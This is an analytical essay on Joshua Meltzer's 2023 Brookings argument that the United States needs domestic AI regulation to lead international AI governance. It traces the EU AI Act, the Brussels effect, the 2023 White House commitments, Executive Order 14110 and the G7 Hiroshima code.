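# Joshua Meltzer's argument that the United States must regulate AI at home to lead abroad

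## The May 2023 article and the debate it entered

In May 2023 Joshua Meltzer, a trade and technology scholar at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, argued that the United States would struggle to lead on international AI governance while it lacked a comprehensive approach to regulating AI at home. International AI governance covers the principles, codes, standards, agreements and institutions through which countries try to manage AI together. Leading on it here means getting other governments and companies to adopt one's own rules, standards or wording, which a country can fail to do even if it builds the best AI models.

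Meltzer makes the argument in a few paragraphs of a short piece for Brookings, *The US government should regulate AI if it wants to lead...*, which he wrote in response to a Senate hearing of 16 May 2023. He cites the communiqué from the G7 leaders' summit in Hiroshima, held from 19 to 21 May. The piece appeared soon after the hearing, and the Alliance for Peacebuilding (2023) listed it in its digest on 20 June.

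### Meltzer and the Forum for Cooperation on AI

Meltzer worked on trade before he worked on AI. According to the profile *Dr Joshua Meltzer* at Melbourne Law School, where he teaches digital trade law, he was a trade negotiator in Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade, then a diplomat at the Australian embassy in Washington, and then a senior fellow at Brookings. He was also an expert witness in the Schrems II litigation, a European dispute over privacy and cross-border transfers of personal data. According to a note in *USMCA Forward 2026*, a Brookings report on North American trade by Anner, Appleton and colleagues, Meltzer edited the report before leaving Brookings for a new role at Amazon Web Services.

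At Brookings, Meltzer and Cameron Kerry led the Forum for Cooperation on AI (FCAI), which Brookings runs with the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels. According to Encompass' short biography *Josh Meltzer*, officials from the United States, the EU, Canada, the United Kingdom, Singapore, Japan and Australia meet there with experts from industry and universities.

The forum's 2021 progress report, Brookings' *Strengthening international cooperation on AI*, uses trade economics to argue for working together. If governments classify risks differently, companies have to build separate versions of the same system for different markets, and the cost is hardest on small firms. The report proposes cooperation on regulation, technical standards and joint research, but acknowledges that countries with different legal traditions will never fully converge.

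The 2023 article differs in emphasis from this report. In 2021 the forum named the United States and the EU as the two most prominent examples of AI policymaking, both built around risk. Two years later Meltzer thought that the United States had no model to offer. This is more likely because the EU had moved much closer to a binding law than because American policy had shrunk, since the two main federal documents on AI risk both date from after the progress report. The article and the report also put domestic regulation at different stages. The progress report recommends that governments commit to consulting one another before they adopt domestic AI measures, whereas Meltzer calls domestic regulation a "precursor" to more effective American leadership. A government can do both by consulting while it drafts, but the article doesn't discuss how.

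### The rules on each side of the Atlantic

The EU AI Act was still a draft when Meltzer wrote. The European Commission had proposed it in 2021, and the FCAI progress report describes it as the first attempt at a comprehensive legislative scheme for AI. Its central idea is that riskier uses of AI should carry stricter duties. In Meltzer's example, a chatbot that conducts job interviews would face stricter rules than one that books flights. The European Parliament approved its version on 14 June 2023. The EU adopted the final law in 2024, with additional duties for general-purpose models, which can serve many different uses.

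In May 2023 the EU's AI Act had not yet taken effect, but American companies were already responding to it. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, gives two examples in *The three challenges of AI regulation*, which he wrote for Brookings a few weeks after Meltzer's piece. On 23 May Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced that the company had agreed with the EU to develop an "AI Pact", a set of voluntary standards to apply until the Act took effect. Two days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that his company would stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the Act. Thierry Breton, the EU's industry commissioner, called the warning blackmail.

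Washington had less to show. Meltzer lists three items and counts all of them as progress.

The first is the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. It offers organisations a voluntary method for making AI systems more trustworthy. The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a White House document, also has no legal force. It names five rights that people should have when they deal with automated systems and describes how a responsible organisation would respect each of them.

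Only the last item, existing law, could bind a company. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, had joined the Department of Justice and the federal agencies for equal employment and consumer finance in an initiative to apply their statutes to AI. An employer whose hiring software discriminates breaks the same federal law as one who discriminates in person. Wheeler quotes with approval the FTC's chair, Lina Khan, who said "there is no AI exemption to the laws on the books."

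Those laws do not cover every harm. Wheeler separates the "old-fashioned abuses" that AI makes easier, such as fraud and discrimination, from harms that American law had failed to deal with even before AI, above all the mass collection of personal data. The agencies needed only the will to act against fraud and discrimination, but they lacked a statute for data collection. At the May hearing, transcribed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Senator Marsha Blackburn similarly complained that other jurisdictions were ahead and that Congress had never put a federal foundation for online privacy and data security in place.

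The United States had no comprehensive approach to AI, but its governments were active, with much of that activity short of law. The R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*, which argues against licensing, mentions a White House request for public comment on AI risks, a Commerce Department inquiry into AI accountability, new guidance on AI in employment, and more than 80 state and local bills, some pending and some already law. A foreign official would still have found it hard to say what the American position was.

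### What Meltzer argues

Meltzer starts with the groups in which governments were already discussing AI: the US-EU Trade and Technology Council, the Global Partnership on AI (a body that grew out of the G7 and includes experts from outside government), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, and his own forum. He adds that the G7 leaders had just called for cooperation on AI, including on large language models. The United States belonged to all of these groups, and Meltzer's complaint is about what it could contribute to them.

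Meltzer's central argument is that the American capacity to lead "is hampered by the absence of a comprehensive approach to domestic AI regulation". Without one, he writes, the United States cannot present a model for how the world should proceed and "is often left responding to other countries' approaches", such as the EU AI Act.

Meltzer's wording is more careful than the title. He writes of "hampered" and "more effective" leadership, which are matters of degree, and he does not rule out some American influence without new rules. He argues that other governments need something concrete to consider adopting, which the EU had produced. He does not accuse the United States of hypocrisy. Other writers base the same conclusion on credibility. According to an opinion piece published in The Hill after the summer of 2023, without robust regulation at home "U.S. talking points in international fora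 lack credibility".

Meltzer then turns to large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, which predict the next word based on their training data. He lists the harms that had increased demand for rules: discrimination, bias, toxicity, misinformation, and threats to security and privacy. He writes that some of these are new and others are old problems that the models make worse. Disinformation already circulated on social media, but a language model can help target it better. Online privacy was already weak, and a model could make it easier to identify someone. His list stays close to everyday harms and leaves out job losses, which Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, called his biggest nightmare, and Altman's fear that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world".

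### The hearing of 16 May

Most of the rest of the article summarizes the hearing. Blumenthal had opened it by playing a statement in what sounded like his own voice, then told the room that software had cloned the voice and ChatGPT had written the words. He presented the session as the first in a series meant to write the rules of AI. All three witnesses wanted some regulation, but they disagreed about what the law should regulate.

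Altman wanted regulation to apply to AI models themselves, and suggested licensing and testing requirements for developing and releasing those above some threshold of capability. He agreed with Senator Lindsey Graham that an agency should issue the licences and be able to withdraw them. Meltzer highlights the international part of the proposal, in which governments would work together on a common approach to licensing and auditing.

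Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, wanted the law to regulate how AI is used. Her "precision regulation" would put the strictest rules on the riskiest uses and define clearly which uses those are. Companies would have to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and, for high-risk uses, assess the effects and test for bias. Meltzer notes that this matches the EU's approach. Altman's proposed licence, by contrast, would apply before anyone used the model, whatever they intended to do with it. Under Montgomery's rules, the same model could face little scrutiny in a flight-booking service but close scrutiny in a hiring department. When Graham asked her whether the country needed a new agency, she answered, "I don't think so."

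Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, trusted the companies least. He told the senators that the industry's preferred plan amounted to "Trust us", and asked that independent scientists be able to examine AI systems before their wide release. Meltzer reports this but leaves out that Marcus also called for a Cabinet-level organisation for AI in the United States and for an international agency, in which he hoped the United States would take the lead. The omission is strange in an article about American leadership, because no other proposal at the hearing linked the domestic and international questions so closely.

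The senators had already discussed some of the issues Meltzer raised. Blumenthal said that Europe was ahead on social media and that "We need to be in the lead." Senator Dick Durbin pointed out that an American agency would have power over American companies but not over what arrives from abroad. Altman replied that the United States "should lead here and do things first", that something global would have to follow, and that the International Atomic Energy Agency was a precedent. He thought this could work because of the chip supply chain and American power over the companies concerned. This route to leadership differs from Meltzer's because it relies on leverage, which a government can use whether or not anyone admires its laws.

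### What the article leaves open

Meltzer sets out the three positions but does not choose between them. He names no bill and proposes no agency. He does not define "comprehensive" or say it must mean a single statute. He also uses "regulation" for more than binding rules, counting the voluntary NIST framework and the Blueprint as progress in "developing domestic AI regulation". The article does not make clear how much more would have been enough. This question became relevant within months, when Meltzer had to assess the companies' voluntary commitments and President Biden's executive order on AI.

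Other commentators that week were more definite. Brookings' *Senate hearing highlights AI harms and need for tougher regulation* (2023), published the day after the hearing, suggested that it might be time for a new agency with the expertise to monitor and regulate AI. It compared the alternative, separate rules for finance, health, transport, education, housing and employment, to the Tower of Babel. A day later, in *The One Big Problem Washington Faces on AI* (2023), published by the technology policy think tank ITIF, Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation argued instead that the United States should "lean into the sector-specific approach", because each industry's regulators know that industry best and because this approach can adapt as new risks appear.

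The British government had just taken a middle course. Tech Policy Press' *Congress Should Regulate Artificial Intelligence* describes a British white paper under which existing regulators would stay in charge of AI in their own fields but consider common principles, including safety, transparency, fairness and accountability. The government ruled out a new AI agency. Meltzer's phrase would cover this arrangement as easily as it covers a new agency, but Omaar's position fits it less well. Sector regulators may protect Americans adequately, but their rules rest on American statutes and agencies, so another government would find it hard to use them as a model.

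Industry support for regulation was also weaker than it appeared at the hearing. Fortune (2023) reported that Altman and other industry leaders welcomed some oversight but cautioned against rules they saw as too heavy-handed, and Altman clashed with Breton nine days after his testimony. Wheeler was particularly suspicious of licensing, arguing that it keeps newcomers out and so naturally appeals to the companies already ahead. Meltzer reports the licensing proposal without comment.

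Meltzer himself raises the most serious doubt in the article. Near the end he observes that AI is developing and having effects much faster than government can react, which he says raises the question "whether the government is even capable of regulating AI effectively". Durbin had made much the same point about Congress at the hearing, saying that the Senate was created to slow things down. Wheeler devotes a third of his essay to the problem and proposes a remedy, an agency focused on AI and free of the old habits of micromanagement. Meltzer proposes none. He repeats that progress on regulation will be key if the United States wants to lead, but he sounds more worried than confident about Washington's ability to make that progress.

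## How domestic rules are supposed to bring influence abroad

Meltzer's May 2023 Brookings article leaves some steps of its argument unstated. The full argument has four premises.

1. A country leads on AI governance by offering a model that others can adopt. *Supplied*, because Meltzer's complaint about the missing American model matters only if leadership works this way.
2. A country needs comprehensive rules at home before it has a model to offer. *Partly Meltzer's.* He makes this claim only about the United States.
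3. In May 2023 the United States had no comprehensive approach. *Meltzer's.*
4. A country without a model has to react to other countries' rules, and the United States was reacting above all to the EU. *Mostly Meltzer's.* He describes the American case, and the general rule is supplied.

If all four premises hold, the United States needs domestic rules to lead well, but having them does not guarantee that any other country will follow.

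Other writers reached the same conclusion by different routes. David Hickton, a former US attorney who made the credibility argument in The Hill in 2023, also had China in mind and wanted the United States to offer a concrete alternative to Chinese practice on facial recognition and surveillance. He said Congress could begin with measures that both parties support, such as labels on AI-generated media, and take longer over the harder questions. The American Leadership Initiative (2024) put an act of Congress first among the steps the country should take to lead on global AI governance. It also thought that many early international efforts already reflected an American model, whereas Meltzer had said there was none.

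### Leading without a world regulator

Meltzer does not define leadership, but every effect he hopes for involves others adopting American rules. In Brookings' *Toward international cooperation on AI governance* (autumn 2023), he expected President Biden's executive order to influence other countries partly through federal purchasing. The US government buys so much that companies have a reason to meet its standards, and he thought international standards bodies would probably develop many of those standards further.

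Meltzer (2023) does not want a single world body to write the rules. In *Toward international cooperation on foundational AI models*, he calls the scattered set of existing forums "potentially a feature rather than a bug", because different groups of countries can work on different problems and adapt quickly. He acknowledges that some governments are left out, that progress in one forum does not carry over to others, and that officials duplicate each other's work. He thinks the G7 is the most promising forum because its members have so much of the world's computing power, technology companies and AI talent. He expects rivalry with China to keep the G20 and the World Trade Organization (WTO) from achieving much.

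In *Network architecture for global AI policy* (2025), Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues later compared this arrangement to the internet, a "network of networks" whose other parts keep working when one fails. They argue that no single government or body can handle AI without building coalitions.

The history that Kerry and colleagues tell suggests that one country can start work in such a network but not control it. In 2016 Japan proposed that the G7 study AI. The G7 passed the project to the OECD, which adopted AI principles in 2019, and the G20 then based a declaration on those principles. Japan had a good claim to leadership when it made its proposal, but a weaker one by the time of the G20 declaration.

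Japan is also a difficult case for Meltzer's argument. In an essay for the Hinrich Foundation, which works on trade, he notes that Japan had no AI-specific regulation and relied on existing privacy law and guidance to companies. Yet it brought AI to the G7 in 2016 and launched the group's work on generative AI in 2023. Meltzer could answer that Japan set the agenda but others supplied the text, since the G7's 2023 code of conduct drew on commitments that companies had made to the White House. That is a fair answer, but it narrows leadership to drafting, and Japan's example suggests that a government can convene others without an AI law of its own.

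Domestic rules are only part of Meltzer's plan. He calls them "building blocks" and worries that they will raise costs and block trade if governments do not coordinate them. Meltzer, a former trade negotiator, prefers that they do this through trade agreements. Governments would work out principles and codes in forums such as the G7 and then turn them into trade commitments.

Some agreements already address AI regulation; New Zealand and the United Kingdom, for example, have agreed to take a risk-based approach to it. Meltzer would go further by borrowing from WTO rules on food safety and animal and plant health. Those rules require governments to base their measures on a risk assessment but let them decide how much risk to accept. He would also extend to AI services a WTO rule, now limited to goods, that requires members to use international standards as a basis for their regulations. Countries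 would recognise each other's tests and audits, so companies would not have to repeat them in every market. According to Kerry and colleagues, trade agreements had done only a limited amount of this by February 2025.

### The privacy precedent

Meltzer's best evidence that domestic rules bring influence comes from privacy, which he discusses in the autumn commentary but not in May. He writes that the United States had no federal privacy legislation, which left a vacuum that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) filled. The GDPR then became a leading model worldwide.

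Bach and Newman (2005), in *Even Giants Need a Club*, trace this history to the 1970s, well before the GDPR took effect in 2018. In that decade, France, Germany and other European countries passed privacy laws that covered both government and business, and set up independent agencies to enforce them. The United States restricted only the government's use of personal data and left companies largely to regulate themselves.

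In 1995 the EU adopted a directive that required every member state to have a comprehensive data protection law. It also restricted transfers of personal data to countries whose protection the EU considered inadequate. This gave the directive reach abroad, because a foreign company could have trouble getting Europeans' data if its own country's law was weak.

American companies first adjusted through "Safe Harbor", an arrangement the United States and the EU reached after a long dispute. American firms active in Europe promised to follow EU rules even when they processed the data at home. Nearly 600 had signed up by 2004, including IBM and Microsoft. Bach and Newman thought it unlikely that such companies would pay to run one system for Europeans and another for everyone else.

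By 2004 the governments of nearly thirty countries on five continents had also emulated the European standards. Seven of them, including Japan, Canada and Australia, had previously shared the American approach. Every OECD member except the United States had a comprehensive law in place or before its legislature.

These figures are for the 1995 directive. By the time the GDPR replaced it, Europe had built its lead over two decades. This strengthens Meltzer's point in one respect, because having a position was not enough without a law behind it. The United States campaigned loudly against the European approach during those years and still lost allies that had started on its side.

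But Meltzer leaves out a practical reason other governments had to copy the EU's privacy law. European regulators judged each country's law, and access to data depended on their approval. They approved the Swiss, Hungarian and Canadian systems and rejected Australia's as too lenient. The AI Act has no comparable test for foreign governments. It sets conditions for companies that sell AI systems in the EU, and a Japanese company has to meet them whatever Japanese law requires. Privacy is therefore a more favourable case than AI for spreading a domestic model abroad.

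### Two routes from Brussels to the rest of the world

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's power to set rules beyond its borders, and her *Exporting standards* (2015) describes how the EU does this through markets. Alex Engler's *The EU AI Act will have global impact* (Brookings, 2022) uses the GDPR to explain the effect's two forms. In the *de facto* form, companies apply EU rules everywhere because one process is simpler than two. Many websites, for example, ask all visitors for consent to cookies, wherever they live. In the *de jure* form, other governments pass similar laws. Engler thinks the second form often follows from the first, because multinational companies that have already adapted to EU rules will oppose any national law that conflicts with them.

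Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* disputes that order of events and attributes the GDPR's influence mainly to legislatures that adopted parts of it directly, rather than to companies that applied it worldwide.

Meltzer's argument is affected by whether rules spread through legislatures or through companies. If legislatures look for a law to copy, an American statute could compete with the European one on its merits. If rules spread mainly through companies, firms tend to follow the strictest one, because a product that satisfies it will usually be legal elsewhere. A lighter American law would then change little. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) thought a "Washington effect" unlikely because they did not expect the United States to pass stricter rules than the EU. Meltzer's talk of a "model" fits copying by legislatures much better than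 it fits compliance by companies.

### Will AI rules spread as privacy rules did?

The most common objection is that AI products are easier to split by market than websites are. Engler argued that LinkedIn would find it hard to change its recommendation systems for Europe alone, because they learn from a single worldwide network of users, so it would probably apply EU rules everywhere. But a firm that builds software to screen job applicants often trains separate models for different jobs and languages anyway, so it can follow the EU's rules only where it must. Engler expected labels on website chatbots to spread widely because they cost almost nothing, but he predicted a limited effect overall.

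Siegmann and Anderljung were more optimistic about the EU's influence. They considered both forms of the effect likely for parts of the Act, particularly for medical devices and some worker-management systems. They considered them less likely for credit scoring, where markets are more regional. But they cited an estimate that only 5–15% of the EU's AI market would fall into the "high-risk" category, to which most of the Act's duties apply.

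Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, also expect a limited effect abroad. They point out that a company can keep selling a banned application outside the EU, so market forces will not spread the Act's prohibitions to other countries. Rules for general-purpose models are more likely to spread, because few companies can build such models and a separate European version would be expensive.

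All three analyses came before the EU's final adoption of the Act. Evidence since then is thin but leans towards the sceptics. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from CEPA, a Washington think tank on transatlantic policy, finds that the Act has few imitators. Privacy Laws & Business names Chile as a country emulating it. Kerry and colleagues report that Brazil was working on a bill similar to the EU's in early 2025, while India preferred a lighter approach. Privacy law took decades to spread, and *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, in the journal *Internet Policy Review*, cautions that it is too soon to measure the Act's spread while much of its implementation is unfinished.

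If few governments have copied the EU, there is still room for an American model, which helps Meltzer's argument. But the same evidence weakens the idea that comprehensive rules attract followers. Ugo Pagallo of the University of Turin, whom CEPA cites, blames the Act's complexity. It combines product-safety audits, tests for fundamental rights and voluntary codes in one statute, so a foreign legislature cannot easily copy a usable text from it. Other countries might be more likely to copy a narrower law.

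Almada and Radu worry mainly that an early model could spread and turn out to be a bad one. The EU has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, so it based the AI Act on its powers over the single market and used the methods of product safety law. Those methods treat risk as the likelihood of an event multiplied by its severity, which works for an exploding battery but works badly for harms to rights that nobody can quantify or that build up from many small intrusions. Most other countries do not face the EU's legal constraint, but those short of technical expertise may copy the Act's approach anyway.

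Meltzer could reply that this is a reason for the United States to write a better law, so that other legislatures have a choice. That reply is persuasive only to those who trust Congress to write one, since other countries could also copy the mistakes in a hurried American statute.

### Why a large market might not be enough

If the United States wants others to adopt its approach, it may not need comprehensive rules, because foreign companies can hardly afford to lose American customers. The political scientist Daniel Drezner, whose work Bach and Newman discuss, argued that large internal markets give great powers their influence over international regulation. On that view, American influence depends mainly on the size of the American market and only secondarily on American law.

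Bach and Newman wrote their paper to correct this view, and published the argument in a journal as Bach and Newman (2007). They agree that a large market matters but hold that a government has to be able to use it. What it needs is "regulatory capacity", the ability to formulate, monitor and enforce rules at home. They break this down into three parts:

- expertise, which depends on staff, budget and experience;
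- coherence, meaning that one body has clear authority and does not compete with others;
- legal power to punish, up to shutting a foreign company out of the market.

Weakness in one part of regulatory capacity reduces the value of the others. In the extreme case, a regulator with excellent staff but no power to punish has no capacity at all, because foreign governments can safely ignore it.

Their best case for the theory is the successful American campaign to spread bans on insider trading. In 1980, only 11 of the 67 countries with stock exchanges had such a ban. By 1998, 83 of 97 did. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had pushed for the bans after Swiss banking secrecy obstructed two of its largest investigations. It publicly considered excluding from American markets anyone who would not waive foreign legal privileges, then negotiated agreements with foreign regulators to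 share information and help with enforcement. The size of the American market does not explain the timing. Between 1983 and 1991, as the SEC began its campaign, American stock markets went from almost five times the size of the main European ones to less than twice their size.

The positions were reversed in privacy. The United States had by far the larger online market, but at least four federal bodies claimed some authority over privacy and hardly coordinated. The EU had specialised agencies that could block data transfers.

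The privacy comparison is weaker than the one from finance, because a company deciding whether to obey European privacy law considers all its business in Europe, not just its online sales, and by that measure the EU was also a huge market. Still, the two cases together make it hard to believe that market size is enough to give domestic rules influence abroad.

This theory is the best support available for Meltzer's claim that leadership abroad depends on regulation at home, and it offers a reason that he doesn't give. In May 2023 the United States had expertise at NIST and some power to punish through the Federal Trade Commission and other agencies. It lacked coherence, because no single body could speak for the country on AI. Coherence is probably the part of the theory closest to Meltzer's "comprehensive approach".

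However, the theory does not support the claim that regulation must be comprehensive. Bach and Newman measure capacity industry by industry, and the SEC regulates only securities. They also describe how the United States demanded passenger records from airlines flying in from Europe after the attacks of September 2001. It obtained much of what it wanted despite its weak position on privacy, because Congress had given customs officials the power to block flights. Strong authority in one field was enough for influence in that field. On this evidence, the United States could lead on AI in medicine or finance through the regulators it already has, a conclusion that critics of a single AI law would welcome. In *Developing a Flexible, Innovation-Focused US Approach to AI Governance*, the National Taxpayers Union argues that Washington was right to avoid a one-size-fits-all framework and should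 help to shape international norms through the OECD and similar bodies. But it concedes that the government has been slow to develop the flexible alternative.

Meltzer's own proposals also suggest that the United States can offer other countries a model without comprehensive regulation at home. He wants trade agreements to include NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which he calls a strong candidate for making different countries' rules compatible. The framework is voluntary and isn't part of a comprehensive scheme. NIST released it in January 2023, four months before Meltzer wrote that the United States had no model to present. An incomplete model can still be worth exporting, though he may have thought that one document on managing risk was too little to count as a model for governing AI.

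Bach and Newman warn that influence lags behind changes at home, because agencies need years to build staff, experience and a reputation for enforcement. Congress created the SEC in the 1930s, and the agency exported its rules in the 1980s. So an AI statute passed in 2023 would not have made the United States a leader by 2024.

### Reacting to the EU

Few people would dispute that the United States lacked a comprehensive approach to AI in May 2023. It is less clear that this left it merely reacting to the EU, since a government that reacts early enough can change the rules it is reacting to.

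A year before the May article, Meltzer and Tielemans (2022) predicted in *The European Union AI Act* that a successful Act could become a "new baseline" for other governments. They also wrote that the draft was unsettled enough for the EU's partners to influence it. The Commission had based its definition of AI on the OECD's, which the United States had helped to write. Much of the practical detail would come from technical standards, and Engler notes that the European bodies responsible for these have worked closely with international ones for decades. American companies could make their case in the standards bodies, and American officials could make theirs in the US-EU Trade and Technology Council.

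Such influence is real but limited, because the EU still chooses the structure that everyone else's suggestions must fit. Meltzer and Tielemans give the example of American officials, who had insisted that any assessment of an AI system's risks should consider how far the system improves on existing ones, as a driving system might if it crashes less often than people do. The draft Act did not explicitly address this. The United States could lobby for an amendment, but it had no AI law of its own to show other governments how the idea worked in practice.

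## Whether voluntary commitments and an executive order count as regulation

In his May article for Brookings, Meltzer regretted that the United States lacked a comprehensive approach to regulating AI. By the autumn, Congress had still passed no AI law. Nevertheless, when he commented for Brookings on President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023, he saw "an increasingly coherent and comprehensive approach to AI governance" in the combination of the order, the voluntary commitments AI companies had made to the White House, the AI Bill of Rights, and federal work on standards.

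The Bill of Rights and NIST's risk framework already existed in May, when Meltzer had found them insufficient, so the commitments and the order must explain most of the change. He also switched from "regulation" to "governance", a looser term that covers pledges and guidelines. He may not have meant much by this, since he had already used "regulation" loosely in May. But the choice of word affects the verdict. Very little of what the White House added in 2023 counts as regulation if the term means rules companies must obey, though most of it does if the term means a policy definite enough for other governments to copy.

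### What the companies promised

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains eight commitments that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made on 21 July 2023.

Their most demanding promise was to have both their own staff and outside experts test major new models. Testers would deliberately try to make the models misbehave ("red-teaming"), checking for help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical equipment, self-copying and bias. The companies would publish each new model's abilities and limits along with the test results. They would guard unreleased model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) against theft, reward outsiders who found flaws, and develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images. They also made broader promises to share information about risks with governments and each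 other, research social harms, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The promises about particular models covered no product available when they were announced, because they applied only to generative models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. According to AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023), the companies had also accepted some outside oversight without settling who would audit them or hold them to account. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced a second group of signatories in September.

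The Biden administration did not present the voluntary commitments or the executive order as regulation. It called the commitments "only a first step" and said that new laws, oversight and enforcement would have to follow. The companies intended to keep their promises until regulations on the same issues took effect.

### What the executive order required

*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) consists mostly of policy goals and instructions to federal agencies. AGORA, a database of AI policies, classifies the order in its entry *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* as applying mainly to government and not to the private sector.

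The main exception was section 4.2(a), which Raul and Mushka (2024) describe in *The U.S. Plans to ‘Lead the Way’ on Global AI Policy*. It required developers of "dual-use foundation models" to tell the Commerce Department about the training, who held the weights, how they protected the weights and how the models performed in red-team tests. The term meant large general models that could seriously threaten security or public health, for example by helping non-experts make weapons. Until the department set its own criteria, the requirement applied to any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' location and computing power.

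The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president emergency powers over industry. Jones (2023), in *Biden shocks Big Tech with an executive order*, quotes an AI security executive who expected the government to be able to sue companies that did not comply. But the section only required companies to inform the government, and it gave officials no power to stop a release. Some commentators thought no existing model reached the section's threshold, which was ten times the one the EU was adopting for its most demanding rules on general-purpose models.

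Other parts of the order did not bind companies. In Brookings' *Will the White House AI Executive Order deliver on its promises?*, Mark MacCarthy gave the example of watermarks for AI-generated content. The Commerce Department had to develop standards for them, but only government agencies would have to follow them. MacCarthy approved of the decision not to create a single AI agency, but he objected that, outside national security, the order gave existing agencies no new powers and offered "pretty slim pickings" for anyone who wanted to compel companies to act in the public interest. He thought only legislation could fix this.

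The order's definition of "agency" left out independent regulators, which supports MacCarthy's point. The president could therefore only encourage the Federal Trade Commission to use its powers, even though the commission's enforcement of existing law was one of the few binding items on Meltzer's list in May.

Unlike MacCarthy, John Villasenor, writing in the same Brookings collection, worried that the order went too far. He thought it stretched a Cold War law to create "a comprehensive new regulatory framework" for developers of large models, and that the government's list of computing clusters would be a target for foreign hackers. But the two agree on which part of the order was binding. The order did regulate, though in a narrow area and mostly by requiring paperwork.

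MacCarthy's objection weakens Meltzer's argument about leadership less than it weakens the case for the order as a way to protect the public. Other governments can adopt a voluntary standard, and Meltzer expected American policy to influence them through the upcoming British summit on AI safety, the G7's code of conduct, and federal purchasing and standards.

### The Bletchley summit

President Biden signed the order two days before the summit opened at Bletchley Park on 1 November. Meltzer thought the new policies gave Vice President Kamala Harris, who led the American delegation, a real chance to lead. Harris said on arriving in Britain that American domestic policies should "serve as a model for global policy", which is very close to what Meltzer had said in May the United States couldn't offer. Raul and Mushka judge that the United States influenced the direction of the talks. It is hard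 to tell how much of that influence came from the order, since the United States would have had influence anyway as the home of many of the leading AI companies.

Meltzer and the technology analyst Paul Triolo write in Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* (2024) that the most concrete result was a set of national AI safety institutes, government bodies that study and test advanced models. By autumn 2024, Britain, the United States, South Korea, Canada, Japan, Singapore and France had set them up, and ten countries and the EU had agreed at a follow-up summit in Seoul to link them in a network. The American institute, part of NIST, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to collaborate on research and testing.

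None of these institutes was a regulator, so the United States could play a leading role in the network by offering expertise and access to companies, without a law requiring companies to cooperate.

Sixteen companies also signed safety commitments at Seoul in May 2024, including Zhipu.ai from China and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. Meltzer and Triolo found these less specific than the White House commitments on testing, watermarks and public reports. But the companies at Seoul also made two promises that had no equivalent in the White House commitments. They would publish the level of risk they considered intolerable, and they would not deploy a model that exceeded it.

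Meltzer and Triolo wrote that events in the United States would probably affect whether the voluntary commitments behind the Bletchley process "turn into something more binding". They were referring to a vetoed California bill, talk of legislation in the Senate and the coming presidential election. A year after praising the American approach, Meltzer still treated binding rules as an open question.

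### How much of the G7 code was American

Meltzer's most specific claim is that the White House commitments became the basis of the code of conduct that the G7 released on 30 October 2023. He repeated this claim in 2024 for the Hinrich Foundation as an example of domestic policy driving international governance. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* lists eleven actions, which include close counterparts to each of the eight American commitments.

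| White House commitment | G7 action | What the G7 code adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Test models internally and externally | 1 | Nuclear risks, threats to democratic values, records of data and design decisions |
| 2. Share information about risks | 4 | Reporting of incidents |
| 3. Protect unreleased model weights | 6 | Physical security, and protection of servers and datasets |
| 4. Reward outsiders who find flaws | 2 | Monitoring for incidents and misuse after release |
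| 5. Mark AI-generated sound and images | 7 | Notices that tell people they are dealing with an AI system |
| 6. Publish capabilities and limits | 3 | Risks to human rights, and regular updates |
| 7. Research social risks | 8 | Disinformation, intellectual property, effects on the environment |
| 8. Build AI for major social problems | 9 | A link to the UN's development goals |
| Nothing similar | 5 | Published policies on governance, risk management and privacy |
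| A brief mention under commitment 5 | 10 | Work on international technical standards |
| Nothing similar | 11 | Quality of training data, protection of personal data and copyright |

The drafters clearly reused the American text. Both documents warn about AI that finds security flaws, but add that such abilities may be useful for defence and "might be appropriate to include in a system". Both also propose "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" for people who report weaknesses, and marks on AI-generated content that identify the model but need not identify the user.

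On 31 May 2023, seven weeks before the companies made their commitments, US Secretary of State Antony Blinken and the European Commission's Margrethe Vestager discussed a voluntary AI code of conduct after a meeting of the US-EU Trade and Technology Council in Sweden. According to NY1's *U.S., EU working to develop voluntary AI code of conduct* (2023), they wanted it to fill the gap until governments could pass laws. Inside Privacy's *EU and US lawmakers agree to draft AI code of conduct* (2023) adds that the code would cover audits and transparency, and that the two sides planned to propose it jointly to the G7.

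In their statement, G7 (2023), the G7 leaders describe the code as building on their own ministers' work, including a declaration of 7 September. Inflection AI's *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* supports Meltzer's account by describing the code as building on commitments like those made at the White House, though Inflection had made those commitments itself and had an interest in their being seen as important.

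Meltzer is therefore right about the code's wording but gives the United States too much credit for its origin. The White House supplied most of the text, but it had already begun the project with the EU, and Japan was leading it as G7 president. The transatlantic talks may also have influenced what the White House asked of the companies in July.

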